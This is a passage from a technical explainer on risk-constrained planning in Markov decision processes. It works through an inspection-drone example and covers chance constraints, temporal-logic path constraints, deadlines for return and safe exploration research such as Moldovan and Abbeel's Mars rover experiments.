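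In optimisation theory, this price is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit. It measures how quickly the average flight gets shorter as the limit is relaxed. Relaxing the limit from 1% to 1.1%, for example, would shorten the average flight by 0.001 × 31.2 minutes, or nearly two seconds. If the owner considers losing a drone far worse than 31 minutes of extra flight time, the 1% limit is too loose.

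The multiplier also lets a planner enforce a limit with algorithms made for prices. The planner picks a trial price, solves the ordinary MDP and checks the risk of the resulting policy. It raises the price if the risk is above the limit and lowers it if the risk is below. For the drone, the search converges to 31.17. The best policy is "always press on" at prices just below that value and "always recover" at prices just above it, so the planner has to mix the two.

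Learning systems often adjust the penalty on unsafe states while learning the policy. Chow and colleagues warn that this procedure is prone to numerical instability and that the policy becomes safe only in the long run. The system may therefore break the limit during learning, which is a serious problem if it controls a real machine but matters little in a simulator.

### Counting an accident once

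The limit row contains the expected number of crashes, while the owner asked for the probability of a crash. For a dead end the two are equal, because the drone incurs the charge of 1 for a crash at most once. Chance constraints on dead ends are therefore a special case of limits on expected cost.

The expected number of visits to an unsafe state differs from the probability of ever reaching it if the state allows recovery. The drone goes off course at least once on 20% of its flights, whether or not it recovers. If it always recovers, it may stray several times on one flight, and the expected number of deviations is 0.2/0.802, or about 0.249. A limit of 0.22 on the expected number would rule out this policy, although the probability of ever straying is only 0.2. The expected number is never smaller than the probability, so limiting it also limits the probability but may be too strict.

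To limit the probability itself, the designer can add a note to the state that records whether the drone has already strayed. The planner counts 1 when the note changes from "no" to "yes" and 0 for later deviations. This at most doubles the number of states. If several kinds of deviation each need their own limit, the number of states can double with each kind.

### A limit for the run and a limit for each step

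The 1% limit applies to a whole flight. A designer might instead limit the risk at each step, which is easier to check. But with a 1% limit on each of 16 steps, the probability of at least one failure can be as high as 16%. To guarantee a total of at most 1% with per-step limits, the designer would have to divide the allowance among the steps, for example into 16 equal parts of 0.0625%. An equal split is usually too strict, because it gives the same share to steps that need none.

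Suppose no action by the drone may have more than a 1% chance of causing an immediate crash. This rule forbids pressing on and permits recovering. The crash probability for the flight falls to 0.25%, but the drone loses the 14 seconds it could have saved. Chow and colleagues mention methods that replace a limit on the whole run with limits on single steps. Planners can then remove the forbidden actions and use ordinary algorithms, but the resulting policies tend to be overly cautious.

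They propose dividing the allowance less wastefully by giving each state s its own allowance, L(s). The starting state's allowance must not exceed the limit for the run. In every state, the chance of an immediate accident plus the average allowance of the next state must not exceed L(s). A policy that meets these conditions satisfies the limit for the run. In control theory, a function like L, which restricts each step to guarantee something about the whole, is called a Lyapunov function.

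The drone needs an allowance of 0.01 on course. It goes off course with probability 0.2, so it can have 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 there. If it presses on with probability q when off course, the check is

0.1q + (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01)(1 − q) ≤ 0.05

This permits q up to 0.376, the same value the linear program found. In a larger model nobody knows the best allowances beforehand, so Chow and colleagues construct them from an initial policy that already satisfies the limit. Their method always returns a policy within the limit, but their proof that this policy is optimal requires the initial policy to be close enough to an optimal one. A limit of 1% at take-off also permits a higher risk after a deviation, such as the 5% allowed off course here, and some designers reject this.

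### Learning a policy within the limit

Geibel and Wysotzki designed a method for cases in which the transition probabilities are unknown and the controller learns from simulated or real runs. For each action in each state, it keeps an estimate of the future reward and another of the risk, and updates both after every step. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

ξ × reward − risk

The weight ξ starts at zero, so the controller first learns the policy with the lowest risk, which shows whether the limit is achievable. The weight then rises in small steps, so that reward counts for more, until the risk exceeds the limit. If reward and risk have the same discount factor, a weight of ξ is equivalent to a price of 1/ξ per accident, so the method in effect starts with an infinite price and lowers it as far as the limit allows.

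One test of the method used a square grid of 36 cells, with 11 error cells along two edges and a goal next to them. A second goal lay in the opposite corner, far from the error cells. On 21% of moves, the agent went in an unintended direction. The limit was a 13% chance of ending in an error cell, from any starting cell. Reaching a goal earned a reward of 1, reduced by delay. The policy with the lowest risk had an average value of 0.442. A policy that ignored risk raised this only to 0.46 and exceeded the limit from two starting cells. The method stopped at a weight of 0.64, with a policy between these two.

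Their second test was closer to industrial practice. A tank feeds a distillation column, which works best with a steady outflow of 0.8. The inflow is random, and over 16 time steps the level has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. The controller loses points according to the squared difference between the actual outflow and 0.8. An earlier method had solved the problem by conventional optimisation, on the assumption that the system was linear and the inflows followed a normal distribution. Geibel and Wysotzki compared the two:

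| Method | Deviation with a 20% limit | Deviation with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimisation, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned policy that observes the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

At the stricter limit of 10%, the learned policy had less than half the deviation of the fixed schedule, but it could observe the tank level, which a fixed schedule cannot use. When the learner also had to produce a fixed schedule, it did better at the looser limit and worse at the stricter one. Most of the improvement at 10% therefore seems to come from observing the tank rather than from how the method handles risk. Learning has the broader advantage of requiring neither linear behaviour nor a normal distribution. In a harder version of the problem, which also restricted the concentrations of two substances, the controller's lowest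 risk was 6.2%.

Geibel and Wysotzki call the method heuristic and give no guarantee before the controller has learned, though test runs can estimate the controller's risk afterwards. The method considers only deterministic policies. For the drone, it would keep "always recover" until the weight reached 1/31.2, about 0.032, when the next policy would break the limit. It would then return the 1.75-minute policy and leave most of the allowance unused.

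They suspected that a different weight in each state could give better policies. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning* (2024) reports a related problem in planners that search a tree of possible futures during operation. Using a single multiplier for the whole tree made exploration either too risky or too cautious, and letting the multiplier depend on the history improved the search. An exact solution needs only one multiplier per limit, but the problem arises when the planner has explored only part of the tree and its estimates are still poor.

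Undurti and How avoided searching for a penalty to place on unsafe states. According to *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs* (2022), their planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead and uses a conservative policy that minimises constraint violations. Undurti and How report that its policies were comparable to those of a slower method that plans everything in advance.

### A minimum probability of success

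Adding a limit does not remove every problem with prices. When failure is unavoidable, a planner must still assign a cost to failed runs, and many constrained planners use a finite price. Roche and colleagues show that these planners are still biased towards early, low-cost failures, although they can fail only as often as the limit allows. If the price is high, the planner maximises safety regardless of the limit.

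One proposal is to ignore the cost of failed runs. The operator chooses a minimum probability of success, and the planner minimises the average cost of the runs that succeed. For example, if a drone in a fleet fighting a wildfire crashes after ten seconds, those ten seconds contributed nothing, and the operator cares only about how many drones arrive and how quickly.

The change makes the problem harder because the objective is now a ratio, the total cost of successful runs divided by the probability of success, which a linear program cannot minimise directly. The best action may also depend on how much the run has already cost. Roche and colleagues give an example with a slow action that is safe to repeat and a quick action that may end in a dead end. The best policy tries the slow action a certain number of times and then switches, which a policy based only on the present state cannot do.

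The algorithm therefore adds the accumulated cost to the state. Costs must be whole numbers, and there must be a maximum budget, such as a battery's capacity. The algorithm starts with an estimate of the best average cost, which turns the ratio into a difference, and adds a penalty for failure to enforce the minimum probability of success. It solves the resulting problem backwards from the point where the budget is used up, then repeats with a better estimate. The result is a mixture of at most two deterministic policies.

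They tested it on 16 versions of two standard problems. In one, a vehicle crosses a triangular road network, and a flat tyre is fatal to the mission if there is no spare. In the other, an agent crosses a river that may sweep it over a waterfall. The comparison was with a planner that puts safety first and uses cost only to break ties. For each version they averaged over 20 minimum probabilities of success:

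| Problem | Average saving, constrained MDP with a failure price | Average saving, Roche and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle with flat tyres | 0–7% | 10–23% |
| River crossing | 0–40% | 23–50% |

In one vehicle problem with a failure penalty of 100, the constrained MDP always produced a policy that was certain to reach the goal, even if the operator required a much lower probability of success. With a penalty of 50, the probability of success was about 94% when the operator required only 15%.

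The percentages measure the cost of successful runs, which only the new method tries to minimise. Roche and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that no earlier planner aimed at the right quantity. But their quantity is also biased, because it counts a successful run as its cost minus a constant and a failed run as zero. Once a run has cost more than the constant, failing improves the score. A planner may therefore abandon slow runs, or even let them crash, as long as enough others succeed. This is acceptable when a late drone is useless, but not when the drone is expensive or there are people below.

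Crashes are rare for the inspection drone, so it makes little difference whether flight time is averaged over only the flights that finish or over all flights. The two averages are 1.18 and 1.20 minutes if the drone always presses on, and 1.74 and 1.75 minutes if it always recovers.

### Objections to a policy that tosses a coin

The drone's best policy under the 1% limit sometimes randomly chooses an action with a 10% chance of a crash when a far safer one is available. After a crash, an investigator would find nothing in the drone's situation that explains the choice. Geibel and Wysotzki consider only deterministic policies, partly because they want predictable behaviour.

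One reply is to make the random choice before take-off. Roche and colleagues choose one of two deterministic policies at random at the start and follow it throughout. If the drone is assigned "always press on" with probability 0.429 and "always recover" otherwise, the crash probability is again 1% and the average time is 1.51 minutes. The crew can then know in advance what the drone will do, but they will also know that 43% of flights have a crash probability of 2%. An owner who looks at all flights together will find that the limit holds, but a person standing below a drone on the riskier policy is exposed to a risk above it.

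Memory can replace some of the randomness. Suppose that the drone recovers the first time it goes off course and presses on if it strays again. Its crash probability is

0.2 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.6%

and its average flight takes 1.64 minutes. This policy is deterministic, satisfies the limit and is about six seconds faster than always recovering. It needs a slightly larger state, which records whether the drone has already recovered once. An owner who dislikes coin tosses would give up less than eight seconds compared with the randomised policy.

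A designer can also accept the best deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, although finding it in a large model is harder than solving the linear program. Another option is to change the requirement so that the limit applies anew at every point the system can reach. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that deterministic policies are sufficient in that case.

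### Objections to averages

A plan can meet a limit on an expected total and still be dangerous, because individual runs vary. Vermaelen and colleagues discuss a limit on a drone's expected power use and advise setting it below the battery's capacity, but even this may not be enough. If half of all flights need 60% of a full battery and the other half need 110%, the average is 85%, but half the flights run out of power in the air.

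The designer can fix this by limiting the probability of the event instead of the average. To do so, the designer includes the battery level in the state and treats an empty battery in flight as a dead end. The planner can then use the same linear program to keep the probability of running out below 1%. This makes the model larger, because it needs a separate copy of each position for every battery level.

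Some researchers prefer measures based on the spread of results or the worst case. These measures can miss the danger if accidents do not affect the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki applied such a method to their tank, and varying its setting from risk-seeking to risk-averse made almost no difference. A constant outflow of 0.8 earns a perfect score with no variation even if the tank overflows, so risk aversion did not penalize it.

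A limit on the probability of a crash still constrains an average over many runs. With a 1% limit per mission, an owner who flies 10,000 missions should expect up to 100 crashes. The limit also doesn't distinguish between 100 crashes spread over several years and 100 drones lost in the same storm. If the second case would be much worse for the owner, they have to model the fleet as a whole and set a separate limit on losing many drones at once.

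## Requirements on whole paths, including a deadline for return

A limit on the probability of a crash covers only whether a drone ever reaches a crash state, but safety often depends on the order of states as well. Suppose two drones both cross a lake and visit a charging station, but only one charges before it crosses. Each drone reaches the lake and the station with probability 1, so these probabilities do not show which one risks running out of power over the water. Timing can matter just as much. A motor that overheats for two seconds and one that overheats for ten minutes may both be certain to cool down, but only the second is likely to burn out.

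Path constraints apply to the whole sequence of states. Engineers usually write them in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

### "Until", with and without a deadline

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) combines these operators with probabilities. Its central operator is "until". A run satisfies f U g if condition g becomes true at some point and condition f is true at every step before that. For the drone over the lake, f could be "not over water" and g "charged". The bounded version, f U≤k g, also requires g to become true within k steps. The formula

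P≥p( f U≤k g )

is true in a state if a run from there satisfies the bounded until with probability at least p. A designer can also set an upper limit on the probability. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Path-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a nuclear plant where one reactor may fail within a certain time, while two others are still working, with a probability of at most one in a billion. Here f is "both other reactors work" and g is "this reactor has failed".

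For a fixed policy, the probability follows from the same one-step reasoning as the risk of a crash. Let hₖ(s) be the probability that a run from state s satisfies f U≤k g:

- hₖ(s) = 1 if g is true in s.
- hₖ(s) = 0 if g is false and either f is false or no steps are left (k = 0).
- hₖ(s) = Σⱼ p(j | s) × hₖ₋₁(j) in all other cases, where p(j | s) is the probability of moving from s to j under the policy.

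A planner computes h₀ first, then h₁, and so on up to the deadline. Without a deadline, the subscripts disappear and the equations form a linear system. The crash probability is the special case in which f is always true and g is "crashed".

The until operator is too strict for some safety rules. If a drone must stay inside a fence until it receives clearance, and clearance never comes, a drone that stays inside forever obeys the rule but doesn't satisfy until, which requires clearance to come eventually. The "weak until" operator, f W g, also accepts runs in which f remains true forever. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) uses the part of PCTL that includes weak until. Any violation of such a formula shows up after finitely many steps, but no finite record can prove that the system will obey it forever.

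PCTL also allows one probability statement inside another, so a designer can require that, at every point of a run, the probability of a certain future event is high enough. A guarantee of recovery requires this form, with a return to a safe state as the future event.

### Optimising a reward under path constraints

Designers used to find the best policy first and then check its paths with separate software. If the policy failed the check, they changed the model and tried again, although Teichteil-Königsbuch notes that there is no easy way to know which change will help. His path-constrained MDP combines the two tasks. The planner maximises the expected discounted reward over all policies, including randomised ones, that satisfy n constraints of the form

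probability of ( fᵢ U≤Hᵢ gᵢ ) from the start ≥ pᵢ or ≤ pᵢ, for i = 1, …, n

Each constraint has its own conditions, deadline Hᵢ and probability. The paper's algorithm covers only the case without deadlines, where every Hᵢ is infinite.

It builds on the linear program for constrained MDPs, whose unknowns x(s, a) count how often the policy takes each action in each state. A lower limit on the probability of f U g becomes

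Σ x(s, a) × p(g | s, a) ≥ p

where the sum covers the states in which f is true and g is false, and p(g | s, a) is the probability that the action leads directly to a state where g is true. The difficulty is that the reward has a discount factor γ below 1, which also shrinks the counts x(s, a), while the probability in the constraint has no discount. With γ = 0.99, an arrival after 50 steps counts as only 0.61 of an arrival. With γ = 0.999 it counts as 0.95.

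Teichteil-Königsbuch therefore solves a series of linear programs:

1. Solve the program with an initial discount factor, such as 0.9.
2. Read the policy off the solution, if there is one.
3. Compute the policy's true, undiscounted probabilities and compare them with the limits.
4. If a limit fails or the program had no solution, move the discount factor closer to 1 (0.99, then 0.999) and start again.

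He proves that with strict inequalities, the loop ends if some policy meets the constraints. If no policy does, the loop would continue forever, so the planner also needs a maximum number of rounds.

The proof has a gap when the system can leave a g-state and come back. The sum then counts every arrival, although the constraint concerns only the first. Step 3 will reject a policy that reaches the required number by arriving repeatedly, but a higher discount factor does not correct the count. As with repeated deviations, the designer can fix this by adding a record of the first arrival to the state.

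In the experiments, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left corner. It earns 1 for entering the bottom right corner and loses 1 for entering a large square in the centre. The first constraint requires it to reach the top right corner with a probability above 0.8, so it collects the reward and continues up the right-hand side. The second caps the probability of entering a square halfway up that side at 0.3, so the agent collects the reward, goes back past its starting point and circles the centre on the other side. The third caps the probability of entering a large square at the top left at 0.7, so the agent switches back to the right-hand route and cuts through part of the centre.

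With all three constraints, a laptop took 0.004 seconds to solve a grid of 100 cells, 19 seconds for 2,500 cells and 12 minutes for 5,625 cells. On the larger grids, the linear programs took almost all of this time and the exact check well under 1%. The results show that constraints can change a route in ways that would be hard to produce by adjusting rewards. However, the problems are deliberately simple, and Teichteil-Königsbuch describes his study as rather academic.

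### Constraints that must hold with certainty

Two years later, *Saturated Path-Constrained MDP* (Sprauel, Kolobov and Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2014) restricted the probabilities to 0 and 1. Its constraints include "visit one state before another", "end up in this state" and "never enter this state". The planner still maximises expected reward under uncertainty, but it may not violate a constraint to gain more reward.

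Such problems may have no best policy. For example, a drone might earn a reward for every minute of filming, with later minutes discounted, but be required to land eventually. If it decides to land with a probability of 1% each minute, it is certain to land. If the probability is 0.1%, it is still certain to land and earns more. Any smaller positive probability earns more still, but at zero the drone never lands and breaks the rule. Sprauel and colleagues prove that a randomised policy can still come as close as desired to the highest possible value. In their tests, their method for finding one was orders of magnitude faster than the next-best alternative.

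In a finite model with a policy that depends only on the present state, the restriction also shares an advantage of outright rules, in that errors in the probabilities do no harm as long as the model lists the right outcomes. But the designer can no longer require a return with probability 0.95, and no policy for the inspection drone can satisfy a rule that it must always get back on course.

### Recording the path in the state

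A policy that depends only on the drone's position can't take into account whether the drone has charged. The planner can add this information to the state with an automaton, a machine with a finite number of conditions and a rule for moving between them. For "charge before crossing the lake", three conditions are enough. The automaton starts in "not yet charged". It moves to "charged" when the drone charges, or to "rule broken" if the drone flies over water before charging.

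The planner then works with pairs (s, q), where s is the state of the original model and q the condition of the automaton. These pairs form the product of the two. If L(s′) lists the facts that are true in s′, and δ is the automaton's rule, the new transition probabilities are

p((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

The automaton adds no randomness, so every path keeps its probability. The probability of breaking the rule is the probability of ever reaching a pair whose automaton state is "rule broken", and the planner can limit it the same way it limits the probability of a crash. A single reach probability can therefore express a requirement on the order of events, provided the state contains enough of the past.

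For tasks that go on forever, such as "visit both warehouses again and again and never enter the loading bay", the automaton also needs a rule for what must recur. In *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints*, Guo and Zavlanos (2017) first find the groups of pairs within which a robot can stay forever and keep fulfilling its task. One linear program plans the way to such a group, and a second plans the lowest-cost behaviour inside it. The robot minimises its average cost while keeping the probability of failing the task below a chosen limit.

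Products can be much larger than the original model. Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan avoid building the whole product in advance by working through the requirements during the search. Some requirements also let the planner discard part of the history. *Planning for LTL with constraints* (2025) considers an objective and a constraint that can each be satisfied by a finite part of a run. It shows that once a run has satisfied one of them, the policy can address only the other.

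### Writing a deadline for return

A promise of recovery can now take an exact form: whenever the system is unsafe, it must be safe again within k steps with probability at least p. Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL*, study formulas of this kind. One of their examples is

AG( P(F⁵ Good) ≥ 0.95 )

F⁵ Good means that the system reaches a good state within five steps, and AG means that the statement it applies to must be true at every point of every possible run. If "Good" is the safe set, F⁵ Good is already true in safe states and requires a return to safety within five steps from all others.

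Taken literally, the requirement also applies after a crash, so any policy that could crash violates it. The designer can exempt dead ends and apply the requirement only in recoverable unsafe states. A crash during recovery then still counts as a failure to return, but the policy violates the requirement only if such failures are too probable.

A new deadline can start at every unsafe step, as in the formula, or only once per deviation, when the system leaves the safe set. In the first case, many periods of k steps overlap, and a policy with memory has to meet all their deadlines. Bordais and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a suitable deterministic policy with memory exists, but that no algorithm can do so for every problem in their logic if the policy may also randomise.

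One deadline per deviation is easier to enforce. The planner adds a counter to the state and sets it to k when the system leaves the safe set. Each further step outside lowers the counter by one, and a return switches it off. If it reaches zero while the system is still outside, the return is late. The linear program then needs the row

expected number of returns in time ≥ p × expected number of deviations

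This row constrains an average over all deviations, so a planner could meet it by returning reliably from easy positions and seldom from difficult ones. To prevent this, the designer records the unsafe state in which each deviation began and writes a separate row for each of these states. The policy then behaves the same way after every deviation that began in the same state, so the average for those deviations is also the probability for each one.

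Suppose, for example, that stronger wind leaves the drone off course after 30% of its recovery manoeuvres. Another 1% end in a crash, and 69% succeed. If the drone keeps trying, its chance of being back on course within k manoeuvres is:

| Deadline | Probability of return |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.690 |
| 2 steps | 0.690 + 0.3 × 0.690 = 0.897 |
| 3 steps | 0.690 + 0.3 × 0.897 ≈ 0.959 |

The drone can promise a return with probability 0.95 within three steps but not within two.

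After three failed manoeuvres the return is already late, so a single deadline gives the planner no reason to try again. A planner that minimises flight time would then continue without another attempt, with a 10% chance of a crash. To address this, the designer can add a second, longer deadline or keep an overall limit on crashes. A deadline that restarts at every unsafe step avoids the problem, because a late drone still has to return.

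Steps may also differ in length. The drone's recovery manoeuvre is one step but takes two minutes, so counting minutes or battery charge may be more useful than counting steps. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Probabilistic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) includes a formula requiring that, with probability above 0.9, the system reaches its target in at most five steps and at a total cost of at most 100.

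### The drone with a deadline

In the original example, every action the drone takes off course leads immediately to another state. The drone either returns to its course at the next step or never returns, so the length of the deadline makes no difference and the planner needs no counter.

Under the fastest policy that meets the 1% limit on crashes, the drone's chance of being back on course at the next step is 0.624 × 0.99, or about 0.62. To require 0.95, the owner adds one row to the linear program. With R for the expected number of recoveries and P for the number of times that the drone presses on, the row is

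0.99R ≥ 0.95(P + R)

The share of recoveries must therefore be at least 0.95/0.99, or 96.0%. Recovery is slower than pressing on, so the fastest policy uses exactly this share. On average, the drone then inspects 1/(1 − 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 1.235 times and goes off course 0.247 times per flight.

| Policy when off course | Back on course at the next step | Crash probability | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
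| Fastest under the 1% limit | 0.62 | 1% | 1.51 |
| Fastest with a required return of 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.34% | 1.72 |
| Always recover | 0.99 | 0.25% | 1.75 |

The deadline lengthens the average flight by about 12 seconds and reduces crashes by two thirds. The 1% limit no longer affects the choice. No policy can meet a required return of 0.995, so the linear program would be infeasible.

The result depends on what counts as a return. The safe set contains "finished" as well as "on course", and pressing on usually leads to "finished". Under the fastest policy with the 1% limit, the drone reaches one of these two states at the next step with probability

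0.376 × 0.9 + 0.624 × 0.99 ≈ 0.956

If finishing counts as a return, this policy already meets the 0.95 requirement and nothing changes. If the owner wants the drone to return to its approved route before continuing, they have to name "on course" as the target.

The requirement also depends on whether the probability refers to flights or to deviations. An owner might require that at least 95% of all flights contain no failure to return. Because most flights never leave the course, the drone could meet this requirement and still fail to return after 21% of its deviations. Path-constrained MDPs, whose constraints apply from the start of the run, naturally express the requirement for flights. The row for the drone expresses the requirement for deviations.

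### Return if disturbances stop

All of these probabilities include the chance of another gust during recovery. Sometimes nobody can estimate how often disturbances occur. Baral, Eiter and colleagues (2008), in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, argue that earlier definitions of maintaining a condition do not suit agents in such environments. For example, a requirement might be that a drone must always get back on course eventually. In constant gusts, a drone that keeps trying may fail it, and so does a drone that never tries.

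Their alternative, k-maintainability, separates the agent's actions from disturbances, which the agent does not control. A policy meets the requirement if, from every state that the policy and the disturbances can together produce, it reaches the desired states within k steps when no further disturbance occurs. If an action has several possible outcomes, this must hold for all of them.

This requirement constrains the policy but does not guarantee that the drone will return in time. If we leave crashes out of the model and each manoeuvre in the strong wind would succeed without a gust, the drone satisfies the requirement with k = 1. Yet in the wind it gets back in one step only 69% of the time. With k = 3 and a gust every second step, a drone might never return even though its policy meets the requirement. The requirement is useful when the probabilities are unknown, because whether a policy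 meets it does not depend on how often gusts occur.

A dead end is harder to accommodate, because once a crash is possible, the policy would also have to lead back from "crashed", whether the designer blames the crash on the manoeuvre or on a gust. The inspection drone cannot recover from a crash, so it fails the requirement for every k. k-maintainability suits office software, or a warehouse robot that people push aside, better than an aircraft. In *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments*, Saribatur, Baral and Eiter later used the idea to check whether a given policy can maintain the conditions for its main goal when the environment does not interfere for a while.

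### The share of time in safe states

For machines that run without end, a limit on ever entering an unsafe state can become useless. If a patrol robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden area on each round, the chance that it does so at least once in 500 rounds is over 99%. But a designer can still limit how often it happens. The long-run share of time in safe states is

lim (1/T) × Σ Pr(Sₜ is safe) as T → ∞, summed over t = 0, …, T − 1

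A constraint might require this share to be at least 99%. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) mentions communication networks that maximise the flow of data under limits on average delay and lost packets. Guo and Zavlanos use a similar measure when a robot has no chance of obeying its task forever. Most earlier methods return no policy in that case, whereas theirs minimises how often the robot enters bad states and lets it recover and continue.

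A constraint on the long-run share of time spent in safe states sets no deadline for returning to them. A machine that is safe 99% of the time may be unsafe for 36 seconds in every hour, or for more than three days in a row once a year. The starting phase also does not affect the limit, so a policy may be unsafe for its first thousand steps and still satisfy the constraint.

For a single drone flight, the long-run share of safe time equals the probability of not crashing, because the drone ends up either finished or crashed and stays there. If the owner instead flies one mission after another and replaces crashed drones at once, the share of flying time on course is a misleading way to rank policies. It is 83% for always pressing on and 71% for always recovering, because each recovery takes two minutes off course. A required share of 80% would therefore rule out always recovering, even though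 always pressing on crashes eight times as often.

Designers can combine long-run limits with requirements on paths. *Steady-State Temporal Logic* (2021) extends a standard temporal logic for this purpose. *Synthesis of Optimal Resilient Control Strategies* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2017) requires the system to complete its repair after an error within a given limit on time, energy or another cost, with at least a set probability. Among the policies that guarantee this, its algorithm finds one with the highest long-run average reward from normal operation.

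## Acting only where a way back remains

The planner has to check for a way back before each move, because a deadline for return does not help a machine that has already entered a place it cannot leave. A rover that drives into a crater with walls too steep to climb, for example, cannot meet any deadline.

If the model is known, the planner can work out in advance where each action may lead. An agent exploring an unknown environment cannot, and trying an action to find out whether it is reversible may trap the agent permanently. Much of the research on checking reversibility therefore comes from work on exploration.

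### Returnability

Write v(s) for the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching the safe set from state s. It is 1 inside the safe set and 0 in a dead end. Elsewhere

v(s) = maxₐ Σⱼ p(j | s, a) × v(j)

A state is returnable at level 0.95 if v(s) is at least 0.95. The sum on the right, without the maximum, gives the chance of return after a particular action. For the inspection drone, whose safe set contains "on course" and "finished", the results are:

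| Action | Calculation | Chance of return after the action |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.99 | 0.998 |
| Recover | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 | 0.99 |
| Press on | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.90 |

A designer who requires at least 0.95 for every action forbids pressing on, so the drone always recovers.

### Getting home with a set probability

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety in terms of ergodicity. An MDP is ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, because they send the agent to rarely visited states and rely on it being able to leave. The assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't return to flight after a crash. Requiring a guaranteed return would be as impractical as the strictest outright rules, so Moldovan and Abbeel require a return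 with a chosen probability δ.

The agent leaves its home state s₀ under an outbound policy. At a random time T its operator recalls it, and it switches to a return policy. It does not know the true model, so it works with a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible models. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a single return policy for which

E[ Pr( the agent reaches s₀ from S_T ) ] ≥ δ

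S_T is the agent's state when the recall comes, and E averages over the possible models and the possible states S_T. The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, so with γ = 0.999 an outing lasts about 1,000 steps on average.

This condition averages over the whole outing, so it is looser than a requirement on every action. If "finished" counts as home, a drone that always presses on can still return in at least 98% of cases, no matter when it is recalled. The policy therefore satisfies δ = 0.95, even though pressing on while off course leaves only a 0.90 chance of return.

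### Simpler definitions that fail

Labeling each state safe or unsafe is not enough, because safety also depends on the policy. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which two policies begin with the same action and use the same intermediate state, yet one is safe at level 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap. The policies differ in how often the agent takes a risk. If an action has a 10% chance of trapping the agent, the agent remains free with probability 0.9 after one use, but only 0.35 after ten.

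The definition asks for one return policy that works well across all the models, because it is not enough for each possible model to contain some way home. Suppose that the way back leads through the upper valley in one model and the lower valley in the other, that both models are equally likely, and that the wrong valley is a trap. Each model contains a way home, but the agent does not know which valley is safe and has only an even chance of choosing correctly.

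Averaging the models into one can also make the planner overestimate the chance of return. Suppose the only way home is up a step of unknown height, which the rover can climb in four of five equally likely cases. A failed attempt leaves the rover where it was. The true chance of return is 0.8, because trying again doesn't help if the step is too high. In the average model, every attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 regardless of earlier failures, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get home.

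### Why the exact test is hard

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. This means that it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that is fast in every case. One of these problems is 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D) and …

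The proof turns the formula into a map with one row of three states for each bracket. The rows lie between a distant state and home. Each state in a row stands for one entry in the bracket, and the agent can move on from that state only if the entry is true. The belief gives every combination of true and false values the same probability.

Consider a policy that goes from home to the distant state and waits there. To return, the agent must pass through a true entry in every row. It has some chance of returning only if at least one combination of values satisfies the formula. A test that always correctly determined whether the chance of return is above zero would therefore solve 3SAT.

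The probabilities in this construction can be very small. With 30 variables, a single satisfying combination has a probability of about one in a billion. The proof shows that no fast test can be exact in every case unless 3SAT also has a fast exact test, but it doesn't rule out a fast test that is slightly too strict.

### A stricter test that is easy to compute

The algorithm uses the average model after all, but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Let P(j | s, a) be the transition probability in a model drawn from the belief, and p(j | s, a) its average. The correction for action a in state s is

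σ(s, a) = Σⱼ E[ min(0, P(j | s, a) − p(j | s, a)) ]

The correction is zero if all the models agree and negative if they differ. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the corrected value is never higher than the true chance of return, so any policy that passes the new test also satisfies the original condition.

For the step of unknown height, the correction is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32 per attempt. The corrected value v satisfies

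v = −0.32 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v

and is therefore 0.6. The uncorrected average gave 1, and the true value is 0.8. The test doubles the chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.4, so a rover with δ = 0.7 refuses a move that the original condition would allow.

The planner first solves an ordinary MDP to find the return policy with the highest corrected value in every state. With these values fixed, it then solves a constrained MDP to find the outbound policy that explores the most while meeting the limit δ. This second problem can be solved as a linear program. The agent takes one step, updates its belief and plans again.

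The solution usually randomises between actions, which sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly in the experiments. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore had the agent take the safest of those actions. Each new plan also resets home to the current position and restores the full allowance for failure. A δ of 0.98 therefore limits the risk of failure to 2% for each plan, but the risk over a mission of thousands of plans can be much higher.

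### A grid and a stretch of Mars

In the first experiment, every cell of a grid had a random height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of the cells next to it. An ordinary explorer jumped into pits and got stuck. The safe explorer avoided drops until it had seen a way back, and in randomly generated grids it uncovered a larger share of the map because an agent stuck in a pit discovers nothing more.

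The second experiment used height data from an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km, divided into 5,000 squares. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°. It moved for 15,000 steps, and the score was the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the terrain:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
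| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
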